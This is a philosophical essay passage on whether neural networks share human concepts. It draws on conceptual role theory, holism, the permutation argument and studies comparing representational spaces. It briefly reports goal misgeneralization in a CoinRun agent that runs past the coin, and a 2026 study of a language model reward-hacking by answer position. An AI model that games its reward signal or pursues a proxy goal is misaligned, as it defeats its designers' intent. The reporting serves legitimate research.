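Huang and colleagues altered each of the five tasks in two ways. Swaps gave the best predictions in eight of the ten cases and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. When Chinese names replaced American ones in the task about John, Mary and the drink, swaps scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own probability. But in a task where the model had to respond as if it did not know the Harry Potter books, the model's own probability predicted its answers about longer passages better,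 scoring 0.931 compared with 0.860 for swaps.

Some states in early layers had an IIA close to 1 but predicted new answers poorly, probably because the model computes these states correctly whether or not its final answer is right. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest that when two states have a similar IIA, researchers should prefer the one that predicts better.

Testing on new questions is a sensible way to choose, but they are a finite sample too. The amounts in the price task were all between 0 and 20, even when the researchers changed the currency symbol or added typing errors. A variable that worked only for prices up to 20 would have predicted the new answers just as well.

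### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin, which is its only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, separating it from the end of the level, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

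In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only ran and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, so the agent seems to have picked up most of its coins by accident.

Suppose a researcher had examined the agent before anyone moved the coin and had found a state that seemed to represent the coin's position. Copying that state from one training level to another would make the agent act as if the coin were where it was in the source level. But the coin in the source level is at the end of the level, so every swap would fit COIN and END OF THE LEVEL equally well, and both could have a perfect IIA.

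The agent's goal could also have been to reach the wall, or just to keep moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, so it was heading right and not for the wall. But the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. The critic and the component that chooses actions had trained together on the same levels, yet they generalized differently. There may be no single answer to which goal concept the agent had.

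CoinRun gives some support to the dispositional reply to Kripke. The agent was disposed to run past a moved coin before anyone moved one, although nothing in the record of its play showed this. A state for COIN and a state for MOVE RIGHT would therefore have had different causal roles even before the coin was moved.

The normativity objection is harder to answer here. The rule in the game's code rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, so in a clear sense the agent should have pursued the coin. But the agent's rewards in training fit MOVE RIGHT just as well. The agent went wrong by a standard that comes from its designers, and a description of its own dispositions would leave that standard out.

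Language models can make the same kind of mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The model learned to choose by position.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities in how goals extend to new cases. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. Most of the agents were trained on one target and then another. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent, in that a ranking based on some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the others. Targets from the first stage of training continued to influence choices after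 the second.

Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in another maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So a concept can extend to new cases mainly by shape in one task and mainly by colour in a similar one. Brown and Young could still predict much of an agent's preference from its training history. A model fitted only to agents trained on one target also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two.

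The most direct remedy is to include training cases in which the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behaviour. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins in any position.

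A small share of such cases is not always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that if one level in a thousand separates two goals, an agent that pursues the wrong one still gets nearly all the reward. In two of their three maze games, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated the goals, while in the third, 1% was enough.

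Training more often on levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward, gave better results. The strongest version worked even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, but it needed a program that calculated the best possible reward exactly. In one game, a version that estimated this reward did worse than standard training.

Armstrong and colleagues instead used their company's own algorithm, which compared images from new levels with images from training and produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. After a person chose between them and the agent trained further, it collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. This approach requires someone who can recognize the right goal when the candidates call for different actions, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise assume a reliable reward for the right goal in such cases.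 Both conditions are easy to meet when the goal is to reach a coin, but much harder to meet for a goal such as doing good.

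## Speakers who hold different beliefs

Almost any two people have different beliefs, so differences between their concepts are easy to find. Suppose Dora is a metallurgist and Eli knows only what most shoppers know about gold. When Dora thinks that a nugget is gold, she infers that its atoms have 79 protons and that nitric acid alone won't dissolve it. Eli infers that it is valuable and yellow. He also thinks that a white ring can't be gold, whereas Dora knows that jewellers make white gold by mixing gold with paler metals.

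We would normally say that Dora and Eli share the concept GOLD but have different conceptions of it. But if a concept is its whole role, they have different concepts.

### From different beliefs to different concepts

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed this problem against conceptual role theories in a book published in 1992. The argument behind it has six steps. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, set out the first three in general terms, and the rest apply them to Dora and Eli:

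1. Some of the inferences that people make with GOLD help to fix its content.
2. No principled line separates the inferences that help to fix its content from those that don't.
3. So all of them help to fix it.
4. If an inference helps to fix the content of GOLD, two people who differ over that inference have different concepts.
5. Dora and Eli differ over some inferences.
6. So Dora and Eli have different concepts.

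Conceptual role theorists accept the first step. The second comes from W. V. Quine, who argued that evidence never bears on one statement alone. If an experiment goes wrong, a scientist can give up the theory, an assumption about the equipment or, in principle, even a law of logic. Quine concluded that we can't divide truths into analytic ones, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic ones, which also depend on how the world is. The inference from BACHELOR to UNMARRIED seems to belong to the concept in a way that the inference from BACHELOR to DISLIKES COMMITMENT does not, but on Quine's view there is no principled basis for this distinction.

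The difference between Dora and Eli also spreads to their other concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) illustrates this with a chain of inferences that leads from "squirrel" to "animal", "koala" and "Australia". If every inference in such a chain helps determine a concept, a difference over gold changes METAL, RING and eventually every other concept.

The consequences are hard to believe. Dora and Eli can't disagree about white gold, because they think about it with different concepts. Eli can't change his mind either, since what he accepts after talking to Dora is not what he rejected before. Even drawing a new conclusion is a problem, because accepting it would change the concepts in the premises. Psychology would lose simple generalizations, such as "thirsty people who believe there is water in front of them tend to drink it", because no two people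 would share that belief.

The sufficiency thesis allows states with different roles to express the same concept, so Dora and Eli are not a counterexample to it. Only the fourth step rules out that possibility. But if every inference counts toward a state's role, the thesis never applies to two real people, because no two people's states have exactly the same role.

Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, calls the move from the argument's second step to its third fallacious. There is no principled line between bald men and men who have hair, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. Block still thinks the argument is "onto something", because a theorist who says that only some inferences count needs some way to choose them.

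The fourth step is also open to doubt. Jackman (1999) argues in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis* that content can depend on all of a thinker's beliefs without changing whenever one of them does. In the same way, the winner of an election depends on every vote, but changing one vote rarely changes the winner. This is a good reply to the argument as it stands, but a theorist who uses it needs a rule for which differences in role change the concept.

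### Counting only some of the links

It is easy to say which inferences count for AND, because three of them determine its truth table. It is much harder to say what counts even for pain. In Block's example, one person in pain says "damn" and another says "darn". The difference can matter psychologically, since someone might have a policy of using the milder word. If it counts, the two people are never in the same state. Avoiding this would require a coarser description of pain, and Block reports that after years of discussion nobody had even proposed a functional property that all pains have and nothing else does.

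Fodor and Lepore also argue that the whole role can't be the content. People understand new phrases because the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts. Suppose a farmer believes that brown cows are dangerous but doesn't believe this of cows or brown things in general. The inference from BROWN COW to DANGEROUS doesn't come from the roles of BROWN and COW. A theorist could avoid this problem by counting only the inferences that hold because of meaning, such as the one from BROWN COW to BROWN ANIMAL, but that requires the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine rejected.

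According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block has replied that DANGEROUS IF IT IS A COW can be part of the role of BROWN, so the role of the phrase does come from the roles of its parts. Anyone who excludes this inference has already assumed that not every inference counts. The reply protects holism from the objection, but it implies that the farmer has an unusual concept of brown.

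David Lewis proposed a more tolerant rule, that a state can fill a role by fitting most of the role's description. Suppose three inferences matter for GOLD, to METAL, to VALUABLE and to YELLOW, and any two are enough. Then Dora, who doesn't infer YELLOW, shares the concept with Eli, who makes all three inferences. But SILVER also leads to METAL and VALUABLE, so it would count as GOLD too, a danger Block warns of. A longer list of inferences would exclude SILVER, but someone would still have to decide which inferences to include.

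Robert Brandom defines concepts by the inferences people should make rather than those they do make. Eli should infer that a gold nugget contains atoms with 79 protons, even though he has never heard of protons, so the same standard applies to his concept and Dora's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that concepts would still have some instability if every reliable inference counted. If gold is cheaper than platinum this year and more expensive next year, the correct inferences change even though the concept GOLD surely stays the same.

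Fewer philosophers now accept Quine's attack on the analytic-synthetic distinction than once did. The encyclopedia reports that philosophers have become more hopeful about finding a workable version of the distinction, though it remains controversial. It would still be hard to choose which inferences define the concept GOLD, since even the inference from GOLD to YELLOW turned out to be wrong.

### The same metal, or no shared concept

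Another reply, from Block's two-factor theory, is that Dora and Eli refer to the same metal despite their different beliefs, so they can disagree about whether a white ring contains it. But sharing a reference is not enough for sharing a concept, since TABLE SALT and SODIUM CHLORIDE are different concepts that refer to the same substance.

A holist could also accept the conclusion. On a view that Block traces to Quine and Donald Davidson, there is no clear difference between changing one's beliefs and changing what one means. Psychology could still have laws, as long as they didn't mention particular contents. Block's example is that anyone who wants a goal and believes an action is required for it will try to perform the action. This law covers Dora and Eli even if they never have the same goal. Block compares the loss of more specific laws to physics having no law about slippery rocks on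 mountaintops damaging cars below. In *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, Senor (1992) likewise argues that psychology could survive even if no two people were ever in the same mental state.

This may be enough for psychology, but then it would be pointless to ask whether a network has the human concept of gold, because Dora, Eli and billions of other people would each have their own.

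### Replacing sameness with similarity

Gilbert Harman and Block prefer to say that Dora's concept and Eli's are similar. Block compares this with replacing belief and disbelief by degrees of confidence. Someone can be 99% sure of each of a hundred independent claims but only 37% sure that all of them are true. If we could say only "believes" or "disbelieves", this person would seem to believe every claim but disbelieve their combination. Degrees of confidence remove this contradiction, and degrees of similarity might remove a similar problem for holism. After Eli learns about white gold, his concept would be slightly different from his earlier one but still related to it.

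Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, doubt that similarity can replace sameness. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but the thought that one is dead would still be false. People will pay far more for an expensive wine than for a similar cheap one. Two landscapes may be alike except that one contains a hungry tiger, and a person's mind needs to respond to them differently. Things are always similar in some respect, and an explanation of what someone does may depend on which respect.

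This is a strong objection to replacing sameness of concept with a single number, but it is less damaging to a theory that specifies the respect in which two concepts are similar. For example, if Dora and Eli both expect gold to be valuable, we can predict that both will pick up a nugget, whatever they think about protons.

Similarity is also hard to measure without assuming sameness somewhere else. If we count Dora and Eli's shared belief that gold is a valuable metal as a point of similarity, we assume that they mean the same by METAL and VALUABLE, which a holist denies. Some conceptions also have little in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people's conceptions of Omaha, where one person grew up there and the other has never visited.

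The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed a geometrical measure of similarity between concepts. In his state-space semantics, a concept is a position in a space, and similar concepts are close together. In a space for faces, for example, one dimension might be nose width, and people would judge faces that lie near each other to be alike. Fodor and Lepore reply that the measure depends entirely on the dimensions. If we replaced nose width with the weight of the face's owner, the distances would no longer predict which faces look alike.

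Two people's spaces may also have different dimensions. In Fodor and Lepore's example, one person thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and another has never heard of Guadalajara. Only the first person's space has a dimension for distance from Guadalajara, and Churchland's theory doesn't define how close two points are when their spaces have different dimensions. Fodor and Lepore see this as the original problem restated in terms of dimensions instead of beliefs.

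### Networks that learn colours from different codes

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that we don't need to match the dimensions. We can measure the distances between points within each space and then compare the two sets of distances. Their method has three steps:

1. Give both networks the same m stimuli and record the activations that each stimulus produces.
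2. Within each network, calculate the distance between every pair of activation patterns. This gives m(m − 1)/2 distances.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

The result does not change if one space is larger than the other, or is rotated or reflected, and the networks can have different numbers of neurons.

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in four codes, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species. Three codes used 12 measurements of each sample's light at different wavelengths, expressed as decimals, as binary digits, or as bumps of activity each spread over five input neurons. The fourth used only the sample's number in a list ordered by colour, so that sample 345 became (0.3, 0.4, 0.5).

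In the first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each code. Each network had three hidden neurons, which lie between the input and the output. In the second experiment, they varied the number of hidden neurons and used only the list code and a decimal code with 61 measurements.

| Networks compared | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Same code, different starting weights | above 0.87 |
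| Decimal, binary and bump codes | above 0.8 |
| Same code, 3 to 10 hidden neurons (second experiment) | about 0.93 on average |
| Decimal code and list code (second experiment) | about 0.3 |

The correlations above 0.8 are less surprising because three of the codes were already similar. Distances between inputs correlated at nearly 1 between the decimal and bump codes, and at about 0.6 between the binary code and either of them. The list code was a harder test, since its distances were almost unrelated to those in the other codes. Its networks matched the others somewhat less well in the first experiment, and in the second the correlation was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training probably caused the lower figure.

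All the networks also learned the same five labels. A network that sorts colours successfully will tend to put two reds close together and a red far from a blue, and this alone would make the distances similar across networks. The experiment therefore shows that networks with different inputs can develop similar arrangements when they learn the same categories. Dora and Eli, by contrast, differ partly because they were taught different things.

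Fodor and Lepore deny that the experiment answers their question. The dimensions of the networks' spaces are neurons, but Fodor and Lepore's objection was about dimensions with meaning, such as how hard or heavy something is. They imagine two people who agree about how hard, black and heavy rocks are, although one of them also thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. If we compared only the dimensions the two people share, their concepts of rock would look the same.

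This example is a stronger objection to Churchland's suggestion that we compare a shared part of two spaces than to Laakso and Cottrell's method. If one person thinks rocks are alive, ROCK should be closer to TURTLE in that person's space, and Laakso and Cottrell's method would detect the difference because it compares all the distances. Their method can therefore compare thinkers with different beliefs, at least in principle.

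A more serious limitation is that someone has to specify which points to compare. This is easy for colours, because both networks received the same sample. For Dora and Eli, we could use the activity that a gold ring produces in each of them. But no such stimulus identifies a thought about protons, and Eli may have no corresponding thought. To pair up their other thoughts, we would need to know which ones have the same content, or find a way to match whole systems using only the relations among their states. So Laakso and Cottrell show how to compare networks with different numbers of neurons, but they answer the objection only where the stimuli determine which states correspond.

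### A language model's concepts and ours

Researchers now make similar comparisons between people and language models. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it produce the word described. After 24 examples, it gave exactly the intended word for 89.45% of new descriptions. Xu and colleagues treated the internal state the model formed from each description as its representation of the concept, and used these states to predict human judgements.

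The results varied with the judgement:

- **Similarity of word pairs:** the correlation with human ratings was 0.776, compared with 0.464 for FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers.
- **Odd one out:** people had seen three pictures and chosen the one that didn't belong. The model's states predicted 52.41% of their choices. Guessing would give 33%, and because people disagree with one another, the best possible score was about 67.67%.
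- **Ratings on a scale:** for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals and speed, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.817.

The model's odd-one-out score is a little over halfway between guessing and the best possible score. The model did worst when people chose by colour or texture, which is unsurprising for a system that learned from text. These figures support Fodor and Lepore's point about respects, because the model's concepts are very close to human ones for ranking animals by speed but much less close for choosing between pictures by colour, so no single number would describe both.

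Xu and colleagues think their results support the claim that predicting language can lead a model to the right conceptual roles, at least approximately. But they measured how the model's states relate to one another, not what the states cause. They acknowledge that the model may not use these representations when it writes ordinary text. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that comparing similarities this way can mislead researchers about mechanism. Grant's counting networks are another reason for caution, because they seemed more alike by correlation than when he swapped their states.

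### What an accuracy of 90% means

Interchange interventions test what a state causes, but usually in only one task. Suppose a network reads a description of a ring and outputs whether a jeweller should buy it. The simple model has one variable for whether the ring is gold and another for whether it is solid or only plated, and the answer is "yes" if the ring is solid gold. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy for the first variable would be evidence that the network combines the two facts correctly. It would not show whether the network represents gold as a metal, has any information about protons, or would answer "yes" for gold coins.

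If the researcher concludes that the network has the concept GOLD, they are assuming that the inference they tested determines the concept. This is the reply that only some links count, so the researcher needs a reason for choosing this link. The assumption is reasonable for AND if the test covers all three inferences. But the task for GOLD covers only a small part of the concept's role, and Dora and Eli could both pass while disagreeing about much of the rest.

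Akeel Bilgrami's view supports a more modest conclusion, that two people can mean the same thing in a particular conversation even if many of their beliefs differ. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two people are discussing whether to put sugar in coffee. Only a few beliefs matter, such as that sugar is sweet, so their other beliefs about sugar can differ. A network that passes the jewellery test might likewise share GOLD with a jeweller for the purpose of buying rings. This is close to what the test measures, but it is less than sharing a concept that both can use in many other thoughts.

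A score below 100% raises the question of degree as well. Suppose the researcher runs 1,000 swaps on a network that answers correctly without them. Three quite different states could each give an IIA of 0.90:

| What the state does | Swaps with the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Works in 800 swaps, while in the other 200 the answer is random | 800 + about 100 |
| Works in every swap except the 100 that involve white gold | 900 |
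| Has no effect, but the simple model predicts a changed answer in only 100 swaps | 900 |

The state with no effect has nothing like the role of GOLD. Researchers can detect it by counting only the swaps that should change the answer, on which it would score 0. The state that fails on white gold is more like Eli's. Its role is very similar to GOLD's, but we can't tell from the score whether the network has GOLD and is mistaken about white rings, or has the concept YELLOW GOLD and is right about them.

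Lewis's rule would let a researcher count 90% as good enough, but a 90% match can't be what it means to have the same concept. Suppose two networks that answer yes or no each have an IIA of 0.90 on the same swaps, but fail on different ones. They then disagree with each other on 20% of the swaps. With a threshold of 90%, each would share a concept with the simple model but not with the other network. But sharing a concept is transitive. If Dora can think the same thoughts about gold as Eli, and Eli can think the same ones as a third person, then Dora can think the same ones as that person.

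If a network fails only on white gold, its response to correction would help show whether it has the concept GOLD. When Dora tells Eli about white gold, he decides that he was wrong about gold and applies what he already knew about its value to white rings, rather than adding a second concept alongside the old one. If a network that learned to recognize white gold in one task also began to treat it as gold in others, that would be some evidence that it already had GOLD and a mistaken belief. A functionalist can count this response as part of the state's role, but a test on a network with frozen weights would not detect it.

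## Concepts that can be exchanged without changing any relation

Without shared stimuli such as Laakso and Cottrell's colour samples, anyone matching two thinkers' thoughts may have to rely only on the relations among each thinker's thoughts. Sometimes these relations allow more than one match.

### Exchanging CAT and DOG

Suppose a small child, Finn, has four concepts for animals, with these relations:

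- CAT leads to ANIMAL and to PET.
- DOG leads to ANIMAL and to PET.
- CAT rules out DOG, and DOG rules out CAT.

If we write DOG wherever this list has CAT, and CAT wherever it has DOG, we get the same relations in a different order. The exchange is a symmetry, a one-to-one function s from the concepts to themselves such that, for every relation R and any concepts a and b,

R(a, b) holds if and only if R(s(a), s(b)) holds.

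If another child, Gita, has four concepts with the same pattern, we can match Finn's CAT with either her CAT or her DOG and keep all the relations the same. Adding concepts doesn't always rule out one of these matches. If CAT also leads to MEOWS and DOG to BARKS, we can exchange MEOWS and BARKS along with CAT and DOG. To break the symmetry, we need a link that only one of the two has, such as a link from CAT to CLIMBS TREES with no counterpart for DOG.

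Even AND can be exchanged for another concept, OR. The three inferences that define AND determine its truth table only if they always lead from truths to truths. If they always led from falsehoods to falsehoods, they would determine the truth table for OR instead. So we can't tell from these inferences alone whether someone has AND and accepts truths or has OR and accepts falsehoods. We would have to check whether they accept IT IS RAINING when it is raining or when it isn't.

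Finn's concepts are a counterexample to the sufficiency thesis if a concept's role consists only of its relations to other concepts. CAT and DOG would then have the same role, so the thesis would imply that they are the same concept, even though applying one rules out applying the other. But most conceptual role theorists also count what causes a thought as part of its role, and cats cause Finn to think CAT. On Harman's wide view of roles, that distinguishes the two concepts. On Block's narrow view, the relevant cause is a pattern of activity in Finn's eyes, and we need to know which of Gita's patterns corresponds to it. This is easy to work out for two children with similar eyes, but harder for a child and a network with a different kind of sensor.

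The simple model for the equality task also has a symmetry. Its answer depends only on whether the relations in the two pairs agree, so swapping the "alike" and "different" states in both pairs would leave every answer the same. We can distinguish the two states only by the inputs that produce them.

### Rabbits, and London on Everest

Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist could translate this as "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage of a rabbit", meaning a brief slice of a rabbit's life. All three are present in the same situations, so the linguist can't choose between them by pointing at things and asking "gavagai?" Pointing at an ear and then a foot and asking whether they are the same gavagai wouldn't settle the matter either, because the words that the linguist translates as "the same as" might mean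 "part of the same animal as". A "yes" would then fit rabbit parts just as well.

Quine later used a more general method, which Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, illustrates with three objects. A proxy function gives every object a partner, and no two objects share one. In this example, London's partner is Everest, Everest's is the Moon and the Moon's is London. We reinterpret each name as referring to the partner of its usual referent, and each predicate as true of the partners of the things it usually applies to. Suppose that only London is foggy:

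| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "London" | London | Everest |
| "Everest" | Everest | the Moon |
| "The Moon" | the Moon | London |
| "is foggy" | true of London | true of Everest |
| "is bigger than" | the Moon and London; the Moon and Everest | London and Everest; London and the Moon |

"London is foggy" is still true, because "London" now refers to Everest and "is foggy" now applies to Everest. "Everest is foggy" is still false. In general, if f is the proxy function, an object a has a property exactly when f(a) is the partner of something that has it. Sentences with "not", "and" or "something" also keep their truth values, because their truth depends on simpler cases like these.

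Unlike exchanging CAT and DOG, this does not require symmetry among the concepts. LONDON and EVEREST can have completely different roles, because we change only what the concepts refer to.

Putnam extended this permutation argument to possible situations that never arise. If Everest had never existed, "London" would have no referent on the new interpretation, so Putnam let the function vary between possible situations. Here, the function could make the exchange wherever all three objects exist and pair everything with itself elsewhere. Every sentence would then keep its truth value in every possible situation. Including such situations in a concept's role therefore doesn't settle what the concept refers to.

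Reynolds objects that the two interpretations don't fit a speaker's behaviour equally well. Someone who stopped believing in Everest would still agree that London is foggy, but would no longer agree that London's partner is the partner of something foggy. This is a problem for Quine, who treated evidence about reference as evidence about how to translate whole sentences. The objection gives less help to a functionalist, because only the interpreter uses the longer sentence. The speaker just thinks that London is foggy, and that thought has the same role as before.

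*The Price of Inscrutability* describes another unwelcome consequence of the argument. A similar argument would show that nothing stops a word's reference from changing from one moment to the next. But if "London" referred to different things in the two premises of an argument, the conclusion might not follow. This is a good reason to think that something keeps reference fixed, though it doesn't show what does.

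### Are some referents more natural than others?

The permutation argument threatens David Lewis's method of defining terms by their roles. In his story of the country house, the listeners already understood words such as "murder", so only the names X, Y and Z needed referents. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) considers what would happen if every word got its referent this way at once. Almost any world with enough things in it could then make almost any consistent theory true, in countless ways. Putnam concluded that a theory that fitted all possible evidence couldn't be false. Lewis found this incredible and inferred that something else must constrain reference.

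David Lewis adapted a proposal by G. H. Merrill, on which most classes of things are arbitrary collections, but some are more natural because they reflect real similarities. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Cats and pencils are less natural, but we can define them in physical terms more briefly than we can define an arbitrary class. On this view, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making people's theories true and giving their words natural referents. To specify what "is foggy" refers to on the new interpretation, we have to define fog and then add the proxy function, so its referents are less natural than the usual ones.

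Putnam replied that any such constraint is "just more theory". If we add "words refer to natural things" to what we believe, we can reinterpret that sentence along with all the others. Lewis answered that the referents have to be natural, and that it is not enough for a sentence about naturalness to come out true. I think this distinction is sound, because a rule can limit which interpretations are correct without being one of the sentences they interpret.

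But naturalness doesn't settle every case. Lewis admits that rabbit parts and rabbit stages seem only a little less natural than rabbits, if at all. Salch's *Permutation Arguments and Kunen's Inconsistency Theorem* (2023) describes a kind of permutation that naturalness can't rule out, though it is possible only where there are special symmetries. Finn's four concepts are a simple example, since cats are as natural a class as dogs.

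Lewis's constraint also adds something to the role. It comes from the referents themselves, not from what speakers say or think or from their causal connections to the world. The sufficiency thesis could survive this addition. The same properties are natural for everyone, so two thinkers whose concepts had the same role in the same world might still refer to the same things. But their reference would then depend on naturalness as well as role. A causal constraint would suit functionalists better, because wide roles already include the causes of thoughts. Lewis did not rely on one, because he thought causal theories of reference fail in some cases.

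### Matching concepts by distance alone

Real conceptual systems may have few symmetries simply because they are large. Suppose we describe a system by the distances between its concepts, as Churchland did. We can exchange CAT and DOG without changing any distance only if they are equally far from every other concept. In a system of 300 concepts, this requires 298 pairs of equal distances. If the system has only two concepts, the exchange is always possible because there are no other concepts.

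Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, tested whether distances are enough to match two systems. They represented one person's concepts by random points on a plane, then moved each point slightly to produce a second person's concepts. A program received only the distances within each system and worked as follows:

1. Give every possible match between a concept in one system and a concept in the other a strength of about 0.5.
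2. Strengthen a match if the two concepts have similar distances to other concepts that also seem to match.
3. Weaken it if either concept has strong rival matches.
4. Repeat 4,000 times and accept the matches with a strength above 0.55.

For two systems of n concepts, the support for matching q with x in the second step is

Σ e^(−|D(q, r) − D(x, y)|) C(r, y) / (n − 1),

where D is the distance between two concepts in the same system, C is the current strength of a match, and the sum covers every other pair of concepts, r from the first system and y from the second.

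When the points had moved by about 0.3%, the program matched all the concepts correctly in fewer than half of the runs with three concepts, 74% of those with five and 92% of those with 15. With twice as much movement, it succeeded in 17% of runs with 15 concepts, where a random guess would almost never succeed. The program could also distinguish two points that had the same four distances to the rest of their system, because those distances led to different neighbours, which had different distances themselves.

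External information made the program more accurate. With 15 concepts and the larger movement, it matched 31% of concepts correctly on average. When Goldstone and Rogosky gave it one correct match at the start, the average rose well above 35.6%, the most it could have reached if the match had helped only with that one concept. It rose further because each correct match helps to identify others. In another test, the program could also compare the points' positions directly, as if they were perceptible features such as size and brightness. Relations alone worked better than positions alone, and a combination of the two worked best.

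Goldstone and Rogosky think these results answer Fodor's objection that similarity presupposes sameness, since the program finds matches without assuming that any beliefs are the same. However, one system was a slightly altered copy of the other, so a correct match was certain to exist. People's concepts also probably differ by much more than 0.3%.

### Text, pictures and sound

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) derived three systems independently of one another, one from a large collection of text, one from pictures and one from sound recordings. In each system, things that occur in similar contexts were close together. Roads and Love already knew the correct match between the systems, so they could check whether, among thousands of possible matches, the more accurate ones also made the distances agree better.

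For text and pictures, the correlation between accuracy and agreement rose steeply with the number of concepts:

| Number of concepts | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

In small systems, a wrong match often made the distances agree better than the correct match did. Adding sound as a third system reduced this problem, particularly with only ten concepts. Small sets of words that children learn early were also easier to match than random sets.

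These systems had near symmetries, though they may have had no exact ones. Swapping two similar things, such as two fruits, lowered the agreement by only 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for things of different kinds, such as a pear and a violin. If two people's conceptions of fruit differ slightly, the best match could easily pair one person's PEAR with the other's APPLE.

Roads and Love showed that the distances contain enough information to favour mostly correct matches, but they did not search for the best match. Most of their analysis also relied on labels people had given the data, so human concepts had already shaped the systems.

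### Translating without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did carry out such a search, on a much larger scale. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Different models produce lists that are not directly comparable. Jha and colleagues trained a translator on a million embeddings from each of two models, with no text in common. The translator had to meet three main requirements:

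- A second network, trained to spot translations, should not be able to tell them from genuine embeddings.
- Translating an embedding into the other model's space and back should return the original.
- Translation should preserve how similar the embeddings are to one another.

Jha and colleagues tested the translator by translating embeddings of new texts into another model's space and checking whether the real embedding closest to each translation came from the same text. They did this in both directions for every pair of five text models, and for each of those models paired with CLIP, a model trained partly on images.

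| Test | Candidates | Correct, from worst to best pair |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from the same source as the training data | 8,192 | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1% to 100% |
| Between a text model and CLIP | 8,192 | 0% to 72% |

These are impressive results for a translator that never saw a matched pair. Without the third requirement, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91% to zero. The amount of data also mattered, as we would expect if larger systems have fewer near symmetries. The translator for that pair was right about 1% of the time when it had only 10,000 embeddings from one of the models, and 81% of the time when it had 50,000.

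Success was less reliable for models with unrelated designs. On medical records, no pair of unrelated models scored above 60%. When Jha and colleagues repeated the training 15 times from different starting points, 14 attempts reached 80% accuracy for related models, but only three did for unrelated models. The main results come from the best of several attempts, so someone with no matched pairs would need a way to recognize a good attempt.

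Jha and colleagues see their results as evidence that networks trained on the same kind of data with the same objective converge on a universal structure. That may be true of these models, but all of them learned from human writing, so the results don't show that a system with a very different history would have the same structure.

### The right match and the same referent

In all three experiments, the relations helped to find the correct match, but something else determined which match was correct. Goldstone and Rogosky had copied one system from the other, Roads and Love had labels for their concepts, and Jha and colleagues knew which text had produced each embedding.

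Goldstone and Rogosky begin their paper with a scene from Eugène Ionesco's play *The Bald Soprano*. Mr and Mrs Martin discover that each of them has a two-year-old daughter called Alice, with one white eye and one red eye, and they conclude that she must be the same child. The maid later tells the audience that his daughter's white eye is the right one and her daughter's is the left. A more detailed description would have distinguished these two girls, but a second girl somewhere else could fit any description, however detailed. Likewise, two conceptual systems could match perfectly even if their surroundings contained different things.

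The permutation argument applies even after we have found a unique match. Suppose the relations allow us to match Finn's LONDON only with Gita's LONDON. We can reinterpret all of Gita's concepts with a proxy function and leave Finn's alone. Every relation within each system stays the same, so the two LONDON concepts still match, but they now refer to different things.

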